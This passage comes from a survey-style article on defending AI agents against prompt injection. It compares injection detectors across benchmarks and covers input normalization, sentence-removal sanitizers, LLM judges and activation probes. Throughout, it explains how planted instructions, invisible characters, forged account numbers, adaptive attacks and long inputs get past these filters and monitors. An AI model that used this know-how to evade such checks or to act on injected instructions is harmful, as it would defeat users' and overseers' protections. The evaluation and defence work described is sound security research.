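| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | 5% | 55% | 78% | 8% |

A team that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which catches almost no attacks on AgentDojo when false alarms are kept rare. Liu measured how well the benchmarks agree using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair of detectors in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, partly because Prismor and Sheltron swapped ranks. With fifteen detectors, none of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero.

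False-positive rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, where the detectors' rankings had a correlation of 0.67. But the rates on ordinary text poorly predicted those on agent outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged about 1 percent of emails but 30 percent of AgentDojo's outputs.

The judges had the advantage of also receiving the user's request, but they caught fewer injections than Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender on both agent benchmarks. Sheltron is the only detector that can take the request as an input. Including it raised Sheltron's false-positive rate on τ-bench from 4 to 70 percent, perhaps because its developers had never trained it on such inputs.

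### The form of the training data

Liu attributes the weak transfer to the form of the text each detector was trained on. PIGuard's public training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as emails with an attack inserted. None of the attack texts in Liu's BIPIA test appear there verbatim, but they come from the same source and sit in the same kind of email, table or code. PIGuard's high score on this test is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on other kinds of input.

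PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts, never inside tool outputs. If recognizing an attack's wording were enough, PIGuard should have detected these 53 at a higher rate than the other nine. It caught 52 percent of the tool outputs containing one of the 53 and 56 percent of those containing one of the nine. Nine attacks are too few for the four-point difference to be meaningful, but there is no sign that familiarity with the wording helped.

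By contrast, Horizon-Labs's developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions, and it led both agent benchmarks. Liu searched the five training sources that contain injections in agent or tool data and found none of the attack texts from the three benchmarks. These findings fit Liu's explanation, but only these two detectors have enough disclosed training data for such a check, and a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases.

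### Changing only the form

If the form of the input causes false alarms, changing it should remove some of them. Liu tried three changes at each detector's default threshold:

- **Removing markup.** README files, which introduce software projects, are full of HTML tables, badges and links. Stripping these out cut PIGuard's false alarms on the files from 24.6 to 5.6 percent.
- **Removing field names.** When PIGuard received only the values from AgentDojo's YAML records, its false alarms fell from 20 to 7 percent, and it caught about as many injections as before.
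- **Declaring the source.** Sheltron accepts a label that tells it where a text comes from. Changing the label from "other" to "tool result" cut its false alarms on τ-bench from 85.6 to 4.4 percent.

The third change does not alter the text. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, describes a related design in which software converts the incoming context into typed entries before screening, so that the detector can identify where an instruction came from.

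All three changes add almost no overhead, but the first two need some care because the model may still receive the full version. A developer who strips the markup only from the filter's copy creates a new parsing mismatch, and anything in the removed parts reaches the model unchecked.

### Why detection hardly improved

With the field names gone, PIGuard's detection rate for AgentDojo's injections rose only from 2 to 3 percent at a 1 percent false-positive rate, while ProtectAI v2's rose from under 1 to 13 percent. With the more accurate label, Sheltron's detection rate fell from 30 to 20 percent on AgentDojo but rose three points on τ-bench.

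Detection at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores. If a change lowers every score by the same amount, fewer harmless texts exceed the default threshold of 0.5, so the false-positive rate looks much better. But fewer injected texts exceed the threshold too, and the order stays the same. The developer could have had the same result by raising the threshold. To improve detection, a change has to move injected texts above the highest-scoring harmless ones.

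Liu's test set for these measurements has 195 distinct harmless outputs, which are those that the planted attacks did not alter. PIGuard still flagged 13 of them after the field names were removed. A 1 percent limit on false alarms allows only one or two, so the threshold has to rise above nearly all of the 13 scores. About 74 percent of the injected outputs scored above 0.5, but only 3 percent scored above this higher threshold.

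Much of PIGuard's apparent success at the default threshold was a reaction to the kind of text in which the injections appeared. PIGuard flagged 100 of the 339 clean outputs in their original format. Of those 100, 39 were among the 195 outputs that the attacks never altered, so it flagged 61 of the other 144, or 42 percent, before anyone had planted an injection in them. With injections in place, it flagged 73 percent.

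The measured detection rates are also unstable, because a few harmless outputs with high scores determine the threshold. The Llama judge caught 55 percent of AgentDojo's injections, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 27 to 75 percent. PIGuard's interval is narrower, from 0 to 4 percent.

Liu chose each 1 percent threshold on the same harmless texts used for the test. This favours the detectors, because a real deployment has to set its threshold in advance. All the attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks, so the detection rates are upper bounds. The false-alarm results depend on the simulated tools but not on the attacker. AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy records from invented databases, while real web pages, long documents and responses from commercial services are messier. Liu expects the absolute numbers to change, but expects the relative results that held on both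 agent benchmarks to carry over, particularly the lead of detectors built for agents.

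## Rewriting the input so that only one reading remains

If a filter and a model can interpret the same input differently, a developer can rewrite the input before either receives it. Network engineers tried this soon after the 1998 findings. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) described a traffic normalizer, a device that sits in the path of incoming traffic and removes ambiguities, so that the monitor and the host both receive the cleaned packets.

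In the earlier example, three overlapping pieces spelled DELUXE under one rule and DELETE under another. A normalizer keeps the data that arrived first and overwrites any later copy that contradicts it, so both rules now give DELUXE and both machines read the same word, whichever rule the host follows. It also works without detecting attacks, which helps because some harmless traffic is just as odd.

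### Searching a protocol field by field

Every packet starts with a header, a series of fields that give its length, its destination and so on. To find the ambiguities, Handley and colleagues went through the headers of four protocols one field at a time. For each field they asked what values it could take, how an attacker might exploit them, what a normalizer could do, and what legitimate traffic would suffer as a result. They identified 73 normalizations and built 54 of them into a program called norm. Four examples:

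| Field | Ambiguity | Rewrite | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared length | A host may stop at the declared end of the packet or read on to the actual end | Cut the packet to its declared length | None, since the packet was malformed |
| Reserved bit, which should be 0 | Some machines discard the packet if the bit is 1 | Set the bit to 0 | None |
| Time to live, the number of further hops allowed | The packet may pass the monitor but expire before it reaches the host | Raise the number to a safe minimum | Breaks a common diagnostic tool; a misrouted packet may circulate forever |
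| "Don't fragment" flag | An internal link that can't carry the packet whole will drop it | Clear the flag | Senders can no longer find the best packet size |

They also rewrote fields for which they knew of no attack, such as padding that receivers ignore, because they might have overlooked one. Fixing a field to a single value prevents any attack that depends on changing it.

### What the normalizer costs

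Some rewrites break functions that people use. Handley and colleagues thought engineers were too ready to sacrifice such functions for short-term security, so they made most of the rewrites optional and let each site choose its own compromise between security and function.

Normalization also takes memory. To reassemble a split packet, the normalizer has to hold the pieces until the last one arrives, so an attacker can use up its memory by sending pieces of packets that will never be complete. The normalizer can limit the damage by discarding the oldest pieces. Because it sits in the path of the traffic, it can also fail closed when its memory runs out, but an attacker might then fill the memory on purpose to cut off legitimate connections.

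After a restart, the normalizer has no record of connections already under way. An earlier design terminated them. Norm instead removes the data from an outsider's packet and forwards the empty packet to the internal host. If the host's reply confirms that the connection exists, norm starts tracking it, and the sender automatically retransmits the missing data. Norm still can't recover one setting, which lets computers send more data before waiting for an acknowledgement, because the two ends exchange it only when they connect. To be safe, the normalizer must either keep records that survive a restart or disable the setting for everyone, which slows long-distance, high-speed connections.

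Speed was less of a problem. On a PC that cost under $1,000, norm processed about 100,000 packets per second of ordinary recorded traffic, compared with 727,000 when the packets were simply copied. These tests ran entirely in memory, but Handley and colleagues concluded that a version inside the operating system could keep up with a link carrying 100 megabits per second in each direction. Heavily fragmented traffic arriving out of order cut the rate to 41 megabits per second, so the normalizer would have to discard some packets under a severe attack of this kind.

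Norm made 112,308 changes to those 100,000 ordinary packets. A normalizer mostly rewrites harmless input, so even a small side effect will occur often.

### The same idea applied to text

A text normalizer usually gets the complete tool output at once, so it doesn't have to store partial messages. A version of the restart problem remains if the agent keeps notes or documents saved before the developer installed the normalizer, since those never went through it.

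The table lists five ways to reduce ambiguity in text, from the mildest to the strictest.

| Step | Ambiguity it removes | Useful content it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard character forms | One letter stored in several ways; letters that look alike | Accents, exponents, words in other alphabets |
| Removing invisible characters and markup | Text that software reads but people can't see | Some emoji and spellings; page content that appears only after a click |
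| Conversion to plain text | Different interpretations of layout and records | Table columns, link addresses, strikethrough |
| Length cap | A model reading beyond the part that the filter inspected | Everything past the cap |
| Giving the agent exactly the inspected text | Any remaining difference between the two copies | The original wording and formatting, which the agent may need to quote or edit |

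*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector for AI-generated text, standardizes characters by replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets, simplifying quotation marks and fractions, removing accents, deleting invisible formatting characters and collapsing whitespace. The procedure always gives the same result for the same text, and a second pass changes nothing. Handley and colleagues tested norm the same way, by running its output through it again.

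This treatment works for a classifier because it only has to produce a score. An agent that received the same text would read the Spanish *papá* (father) as *papa* (potato), and 10² as 102. A milder rule that only combines an e and its accent into é loses nothing a reader would notice, but it leaves look-alike letters unchanged.

Models can sometimes act on characters that people can't see. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found that models decoded such text much better when they had access to tools, and recommends removing it before the model receives the input. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, removes several kinds of invisible character and replaces control characters with a visible symbol, but doesn't promise a complete defence. Taken literally, its description exempts only tabs from replacement, so line breaks would be replaced too. Removing invisible characters can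 also damage legitimate text, since Persian spelling uses one inside many words and another holds some emoji together. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends logging whatever normalization drops or changes, and showing invisible characters in a visible form when they occur in code.

Developers often remove markup from web pages mainly to save money. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) describes software that strips scripts, styling and hidden elements before a model reads the page, cutting the token count by up to 85 percent. At that rate, a 12,000-token page would shrink to 1,800 tokens and fit into a 2,048-token inspection window. But the agent would also lose content that designers hide until a visitor clicks, such as the answers in a list of frequently asked questions.

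Converting a document to plain text can change its meaning. A clause that the parties to a contract have crossed out may appear in the plain text as if it were still in force. Removing the characters that mark structure, such as brackets and quotation marks, is even riskier, because code and web addresses need many of them. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) rates sanitization as effective against forged records but very damaging to usefulness.

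A length cap withholds from the agent any text the filter can't read, similar to cutting a network packet to its declared length. The developer can reduce how much is withheld by having the tool return less, for example ten search results instead of a hundred.

### Why both programs need the cleaned copy

All of these steps depend on the model receiving the rewritten text. In the notation used for network monitors, the filter judges *M*(*x*) and the model acts on *H*(*x*). Let *N*(*x*) be the normalized input. If the filter and the model both receive *N*(*x*), the filter judges *M*(*N*(*x*)) and the model acts on *H*(*N*(*x*)), so whatever *N* removed cannot affect either. If only the filter receives *N*(*x*), the model still acts on *H*(*x*).

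Cleaning only the filter's copy can reduce false alarms, as in Liu's README test, but it can be worse than cleaning neither the filter's copy nor the model's. A filter that reads a raw email might flag a hidden paragraph. If the software deletes that paragraph from the filter's copy only, the filter can't flag it, and the model still receives it. Cleaning only the filter's copy does no harm in a detector like *DeBERTa-ConPara*, where no agent acts on the text afterwards.

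The safer design is to clean the text once and use that copy everywhere. In its experiments, *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) gives the same filtered text to two models, one that writes questions about the text and one that answers them. The experiments also measure retention, the share of legitimate characters that survive the filtering, which would be useful to measure for any text normalizer.

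If an agent edits a normalized copy of a document and saves it over the original, the document permanently loses the accents and formatting that normalization removed. The software could apply the edits to the original instead, but it would then have to match passages between the two versions.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme form of rewriting. Software replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a web page with labelled placeholders, so the agent never sees them. If the agent needs information from the hidden text, it asks a second, isolated model, which may answer only with a number, a date, a yes or no, or an option from a list. Such an answer can't contain an instruction, though it may be wrong.

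Across ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the attacks succeeded. The guarantee depends on correct labels for the untrusted parts of each page, and the main tests assume that the site's owner provides them. The agent also can't quote a review unless the system makes an exception, such as asking the user to approve the text first.

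### Removing the suspicious part

Most rewriting so far applies the same rules to every input. Some defences instead look for injected passages and delete them, so the agent can use the rest.

Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* that a language model asked to write a clean version of a text may follow the injected instruction while rewriting it. Their method, SONAR, instead uses a model that generates no text and only scores whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. SONAR deletes sentences that fit badly with the user's request, along with closely related neighbours. They report that attacks almost never succeeded in their tests.

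Fixed rules avoid the rewriting risk too. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses them to remove forged chat messages and text that addresses the agent, and keeps most of the deleted passages as evidence. A second model can reopen some blocked actions, but it cannot approve a payment to an account that appears in a deleted passage. Without this restriction, that model once approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

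AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded in any of SPILLWAY's twelve combinations of model and task suite. This is weak evidence that the text-removal rules work, because one of them matches that attack's template. SPILLWAY also checks the destination of each action separately, and that check doesn't depend on recognizing the attack's wording.

### PISanitizer

*PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds injections by giving a document to a small open model and telling it to do whatever the document says. The model generates only one token, and the software examines the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. If the document contains an instruction, the instruction's tokens should receive unusually high weights.

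To reduce noise, the software averages the weights within each layer of the model and uses the highest layer average for each token. It smooths these values along the text, joins neighbouring peaks into groups, and deletes the strongest group if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats the process up to a fixed number of times in case there are other injections. The protected model receives the remaining text.

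Geng and colleagues argue that this puts attackers in a dilemma, because the more compelling an instruction is, the more attention it should attract. Their results on six collections of long documents fit the argument. Attacks on an undefended Llama model succeeded between 27 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the attack and the collection. PISanitizer cut this to at most 4 percent, and six attacks designed to defeat it did no better. PISanitizer took about 1.8 seconds per document and deleted less than one token on average from harmless ones. On documents with injections, it sometimes also deleted legitimate text, which slightly reduced performance on programming tasks.

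*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the earlier work, found a very different result when it tested defences against an attacker that rewrites its injection based on how the defence reacts. The table gives averages over 13 datasets for three defences that remove text. DataFilter uses a model trained to output a cleaned version of the input, and PromptArmor prompts a general-purpose model to find the injection.

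| Defence | Task score without attack (0 to 1) | Fixed combination of known attacks | Plain request | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 0.74 | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| DataFilter | 0.63 | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 58% | 50% | 92% |

PISanitizer was by far the best of the three against fixed attacks and did no measurable harm when there was no attack, but the adaptive attacker defeated it most of the time. This may be because PISanitizer measures how a small model reacts when told to follow every instruction, while the protected model has a different task and, in these tests, was a different model. An injection may therefore influence the protected model without attracting much attention from the small one. The earlier attacks designed against PISanitizer may have been too weak to find such cases.

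Results also varied between agent benchmarks. PISanitizer reduced attack success from 42 to 7 percent on AgentDojo, but not on the web-page benchmark WASP, where the rate was 37 percent without it and 38 percent with it.

### MINE

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) keeps the passages most relevant to the user's question and discards the rest, without trying to detect injections. This approach assumes that an injected instruction will usually be unrelated to the question.

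MINE splits a document into short passages and represents each one, and the question, as a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It then looks for a set of passages *S* with a high value of

−½ log(1 − *c*²) − α*V*

where *c* is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the passages (1 if they point in the same direction), and *V* measures how far the passages are spread around that average. The first term estimates the mutual information between the question and the passages, or how much one reveals about the other. The second penalizes sets with an outlier, and α controls the size of the penalty. Even 100 passages have about 10³⁰ possible subsets, so MINE gives each passage an adjustable weight, improves the weights step by step, and keeps a fixed number of passages with the highest weights.

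In a test on short texts with a 3-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time without the penalty and 0.5 percent with it.

For long texts, Phan and colleagues built a benchmark of 694 questions with contexts averaging 4,032 words. Across three models and five kinds of static attack, the success rate was at most 3.31 percent, reached on the smallest model. Against a 70-billion-parameter model, static attacks succeeded 0.43 percent of the time on average, but an attacker who knew the method and its settings succeeded 23.20 percent of the time. The share of questions the model answered correctly also fell, from 89 to 65 percent. Without a defence, the same attacker succeeded 99 percent of the time.

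MINE also caps the input's length, since the model receives the same number of passages however long the document is. Unlike truncation, it selects them from the whole document. But the benchmark suits this approach unusually well, because its creators selected questions that a single sentence can answer. A user who asks whether a contract contains anything unusual needs passages that don't resemble the question, and a summary needs material from throughout the document. Phan and colleagues also warn that their way of splitting text assumes ordinary prose and may work poorly on code, tables and JSON, which make up much of what agents read.

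### What rewriting can't settle

Handley and colleagues found one ambiguity that their normalizer could not remove. TCP lets a sender mark a character as urgent. If the message is "robot" and the mark points to the b, the receiving application may read "robot" or "root", depending on one of its settings. Both readings are valid, and the packet doesn't determine which one the application will use.

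A monitor can handle this case by following both readings in parallel, but that is practical only if there are few readings. In another example from the same paper, a four-letter word with two candidates for each letter has 16 readings, and each further letter would double the number. Nobody can list all the ways a language model might act on an English sentence.

Suppose a supplier emails to say that its bank account has changed. An agent asked to summarize the email should report the new account number, but if the agent is asked to pay the supplier's bill, that number determines where the money goes. A SPILLWAY rule removes such claims along with the account number, which protects the user from a fraudulent email but also discards the information when the supplier really has changed banks. The email's text can be identical whatever the task and whether or not the claim is true, so no standard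 form could separate these cases.

In one *PIArena* test, the injected text may contain no instruction, only false information that leads the model to a wrong answer. The attack succeeded 81 percent of the time without a defence, 67 percent with PISanitizer, 78 percent with DataFilter and 82 percent with PromptArmor. A false statement in plain text can look exactly like a true one, and a model that relies on it is still answering from the document, as the user asked.

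## Building a filter that reads as the model reads

Normalization changes the traffic so that every host reads it the same way. Active mapping, which network researchers introduced in 2003, changes the monitor instead. The monitor records how each host resolves ambiguities and applies the same rules when it reconstructs that host's traffic.

A mapping program tests each host in advance by sending it harmless packets that different operating systems handle differently and recording the responses. In the DELETE example, it could send overlapping pieces of a message that the host normally echoes back. The echo would show whether the host kept the older or the newer data. The program also measures the route to each host, such as the number of hops, so that the monitor can tell which packets will expire on the way. It stores the results in a profile for each host, and when real traffic arrives,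 the monitor interprets it according to the destination's profile.

Active mapping avoids a normalizer's side effects because looking up a profile takes little time and leaves the packets unchanged. Its inventors built a prototype and adapted a working monitor to use the profiles. They mapped about 6,700 real hosts and found that operating systems varied widely in how they treated ambiguous traffic.

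A profile is correct only while the host stays the same. An update can change the operating system's rules, and a network may reassign a laptop's address to a different machine. Until someone repeats the mapping, the monitor applies the wrong rules without warning, as with the outdated overlap rules in Snort and Suricata. Some behaviour also depends on application settings that a host profile may not include, such as the one that determines whether an application reads "robot" or "root".

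### Three ways to copy a model's reading

A developer can't map a language model this way, because nobody can list the rules by which it reacts to English sentences. But a filter can share some of the steps by which the model reads:

| Approach | What the filter shares with the model | Added cost | Remaining difference | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched preprocessing | Tokens, template and context | A classifier with a long window | The classifier understands less than the model | Anyone who knows the model's tokenizer and template |
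| Large model as judge | Much of the ability to understand text | Up to a second full reading | The judge has a different task | Anyone |
| Activation probe | The model's own processing | Almost none | A small classifier interprets the processing | Whoever runs the model |

### The same tokens, template and context

With matched preprocessing, the software builds the model's input once and gives the same sequence of tokens to the filter. The filter then receives the same extracted text and speaker markers as the model, along with everything from earlier in the task. This removes most of the parsing mismatches described above, and it also prevents truncation if the filter's window is as long as the model's.

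An existing filter can't simply switch to another tokenizer. A tokenizer gives each token a number, and the filter learns during training what each number stands for. The same number usually stands for a different token in another model's vocabulary. The developer has to train a new filter, and the easiest way is to start from a small model that uses the protected model's tokenizer.

The template also causes problems. Fomin (2026) points out in *When Benchmarks Lie* that Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard, another Meta filter, cannot represent an agent's tool definitions or a conversation in which the speakers don't strictly alternate. More context helps only if the filter has learned to use it. For example, Sheltron's false alarms rose steeply when Liu added the user's request to its input.

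Some evidence that context helps comes from a different kind of filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic uses to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Here the attacker is the user, and the filter looks for harmful requests and answers rather than instructions planted by an outsider.

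An earlier version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer alone. Attackers got past them with answers whose meaning was clear only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the preceding conversation. People hired to attack the two systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old one and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one.

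The new system's rate is about half the old one's, but the numbers are small. If both systems had been equally vulnerable, testers would still have made two or fewer finds in the second test about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models. The effort required also hints that the change helped, since testers found four attacks on the old system that worked for all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours each, and only one on the new system, after 100 hours. The exchange classifier cost about 50 percent more to run.

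For agents, such a filter would need more computation mainly because the inputs are long. Both the small detectors and the large models are transformers. In a standard transformer, part of the computation compares tokens with one another, and that part quadruples when the input doubles in length. A filter also has to be large enough to interpret what it reads. A classifier with 100 million parameters could receive the same million tokens as the protected model and still misinterpret a passage that the model interprets correctly.

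### Asking a large model to judge

A large language model used as a filter, usually called an LLM judge, understands much more. The developer writes a prompt that asks a question about the text, and the model's answer becomes the verdict. Liu asked two judges a yes-or-no question about each tool output. Instead of letting them write out an answer, Liu used the probability that the first word would be "Yes" rather than "No" as the score, so a developer can adjust the threshold for flagging text. On both agent benchmarks, these judges caught fewer injections than the best small detectors.

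The wording of the prompt can greatly affect how many injections a judge catches and how many harmless texts it flags. Fomin tried four prompts with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 texts. With one prompt, the judge caught 11 percent of the indirect injections and flagged 1.4 percent of the harmless texts. With another, which told the model to act as a security analyst, it caught 93 percent but flagged 19 percent of the harmless texts, including 91 percent of the ordinary emails from BIPIA. These judges answered only yes or no, so a developer couldn't reduce the false alarms by raising a threshold.

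Larger models may be less sensitive to wording. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried eight alternatives to their prompt for Gemini judges and saw no significant improvement. But their colleagues had already prepared the original prompt for this purpose, and the task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

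A judge also takes time. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured about 1 second per text for PromptArmor, a judge of this kind, and 0.01 seconds for Prompt Guard. PromptArmor's false alarm rate in their tests was low, at 1.3 percent, but it missed 46 percent of the injections.

Suppose a developer ignores the cost and uses a second copy of the protected model as the judge, so that the tokenizer, window and model all match. The judge still processes the text differently, because a language model's processing of each token depends on the tokens before it. For the judge, those earlier tokens include a request to look for injections, while for the agent they include a request to, say, pay a bill. In the notation used earlier, *M*(*x*) and *H*(*x*) can differ even though the same model computes both.

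The judge is also exposed to the attack it is meant to detect. Datta and colleagues warned that a model asked to clean a text might obey an instruction in it, and a model asked to assess the text runs the same risk.

### How an activation probe works

An activation probe avoids a second reading altogether. It's a small classifier whose input is the protected model's internal state while the model processes the text. A simple probe works in four steps:

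1. **Internal vectors.** The model turns each token into a vector, which each of its layers then updates using information from earlier tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Fomin and Zou and colleagues used, there are 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 numbers, called activations. The probe takes the vector **x**ⱼ for token *j* from a chosen layer.
2. **A linear score.** The probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. This gives the token a score *z*ⱼ = **w** · **x**ⱼ + *b*.
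3. **Pooling.** A rule combines the scores of all the tokens into one score *z*. It may take their average, the highest of them, or just the score of the last token, whose vector can contain information about everything before it.
4. **A threshold.** A standard function, 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), converts *z* to a number between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the text if this number reaches the threshold.

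To find the weights, the developer runs the model on labelled examples, saves the vectors and trains the probe on them. The model doesn't change. Running the probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the vectors anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

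The probe computes its score from the activations that an input produces in the protected model, and the model's next action depends on those same activations. No second program extracts the text, splits it into tokens or works out who is speaking, so the probe and the model can't disagree about these steps. The probe also has no separate inspection window, because every token that the model reads has an activation vector. If an agent reads half of an instruction in one email and half in another, the vectors for the second email can reflect the first, whereas a filter that screens each email separately gets only one half at a time.

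The remaining weakness is *g*, which reduces thousands of numbers per token to a single score, using weights learned from a limited set of examples. An injection can change what the model does without changing the activations in the direction that the probe measures. The probe then produces the wrong result despite receiving all the information it needed, which makes this a misclassification rather than a parsing mismatch.

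An ordinary filter screens a tool output before it enters the context window, which is also how Anthropic describes the "prompt-injection probe" in its coding agent, Claude Code. A probe on the agent's own activations can't score the text until the model has processed it, so the deployment has to hold back the next tool call until the score is ready. If the probe flags the text, the deployment must remove it and resume from the model's state before it processed that text.

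### PIShield

Zou and colleagues built PIShield to detect planted instructions. They assumed that a model trained to follow instructions must represent, somewhere in its activations, whether a text contains an instruction. They collected 10,000 harmless texts and 10,000 texts with an added instruction, some of them up to 10,000 words long. They ran each text through the Llama model, took the last token's vector at every layer, and kept the layer whose vectors best separated the two groups.

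PIShield flagged 0.5 percent of harmless texts and missed 1.4 percent of injected ones on average across its test collections. A check took about 0.03 seconds, which is slower than the small text detectors but roughly thirty times faster than PromptArmor. The same procedure failed on a version of Llama not yet trained to follow instructions, where no layer separated injected texts from harmless ones well. This supports the idea that the signal comes from instruction training, which makes models useful but also vulnerable to injection.

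PIShield, however, runs the model on the untrusted text alone, in a separate chat with a generic system prompt, rather than using the agent's own pass over the text. That chat omits the user's request and the rest of the agent's context. PIShield detects whether a text contains an instruction, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions can cause false alarms.

The two long-document collections in their tests were also fairly easy, because each injected document contained several copies of an instruction with one fixed pattern. PIShield missed at most 2 percent there, but Liu and colleagues found that it missed 13 to 85 percent on the long documents of *LongPIBench*, possibly because it relies on the vector of the last token. That vector would have to preserve some trace of an instruction that the model read thousands of tokens earlier.

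Zou and colleagues also tested PIShield against an attack with full access to the probe and both models, and PIShield missed at most 2 percent of the injections. They suggest that an instruction strong enough to steer the model will always be visible in the activations. That may be true, but PISanitizer's creators argued much the same about attention, and a stronger adaptive attacker later defeated their method. PIShield's adaptive test used only short texts.

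### Unfamiliar inputs

A probe can look excellent in testing because its test texts come from the same collections as its training texts. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured this effect by training probes on four language models, using about 105,000 texts from 18 collections. The texts included planted instructions, jailbreaks, harmful requests and harmless material.

In the usual test, the developer mixes all the collections and sets aside a random fifth of the texts. Fomin compared this with a stricter method that trains the probe on all the collections but one and tests it on the one left out. For the Llama model, a malicious text scored higher than a harmless one in 99.6 percent of random pairs under the usual test, but only 91.2 percent under the stricter one. The gap was 8 points for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and more than 15 for two small Qwen models.

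Results varied widely around the averages. InjecAgent is a collection of instructions planted in tool outputs, the kind of attack an agent's filter has to handle. The probe on the Llama model caught 98.9 percent of them without having been trained on InjecAgent. A probe on the smaller Qwen model, trained on the same collections as the Llama probe, caught none. When the Enron collection was left out of training instead, the Llama probe flagged 17 percent of its ordinary business emails.

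Many of the collections contain only malicious texts or only harmless ones, so a probe can do well by recognizing the source. A text in the format of the Enron emails, for example, is always harmless. The activations contain this information, since a classifier that Fomin trained to identify a text's source from the Llama model's final layer was right 89 percent of the time. But when Fomin took a related probe and removed 14 features that seemed to serve as such shortcuts, its performance hardly changed, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources failed to close it.

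The probe still compared well with the alternatives. It caught 68 percent of indirect injections from collections it had not trained on, while the best usable judge prompt caught 46 percent, with both flagging about 3.5 percent of harmless texts. Fomin also tested two dedicated text detectors. One missed 92 percent of indirect injections, and the other flagged 82 percent of harmless texts. So probes seem to generalize better than many text filters, though by much less than their usual test scores suggest.

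### Long inputs and the choice of pooling

A probe has no window, but pooling can cause the same problems as splitting a document into chunks. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short suspicious passage, while using the highest score means each extra token could trigger a false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both effects on Gemini 2.5 Flash while preparing probes for deployment to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, then tested them on short attacks of under 10,000 tokens and on long attacks that combined a harmful request with large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

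| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Probe, learned weighted average ("attention probe") | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| The same, trained on long inputs too | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Probe, highest running average | 11% | 2% | 14% |
| Probe, highest single tokens on 20 learned scores | 10% | 0% | 82% |
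| Probe, highest weighted average over ten tokens | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |

The probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14 percent of short attacks and practically all the long ones. An attention probe, which gives more weight to tokens that look important but still spreads its weights over the whole input, missed 88 percent of the long attacks. (This contradicts the paper's text, which describes the probe as raising too many alarms on long inputs.) A probe that relied on the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long attack but also flagged four-fifths of the harmless inputs.

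The best compromise was to calculate a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and take the highest one. A single odd token then can't easily set off an alarm, and a short harmful passage isn't diluted by a million harmless tokens. As in chunking, the probe scores small pieces, but the model has already read the entire input, so the vectors in each piece can reflect text from far outside it.

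Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about as well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones because the saved activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. A separate threshold for long inputs might also have helped, as Szczepaniak and colleagues found for DeFuse. The attention probe flagged none of the long harmless inputs, so its threshold could have been lower, but the published error rates don't show how many attacks a lower one would have caught.

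One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also did worse on long attacks. It missed 55 percent of them, five times its miss rate on short ones, even though it could accept the whole input.

Filters also face unfamiliar inputs other than long ones. The probe with the best compromise missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42 percent of those that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 14 and 21 percent respectively. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

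### Probes in use

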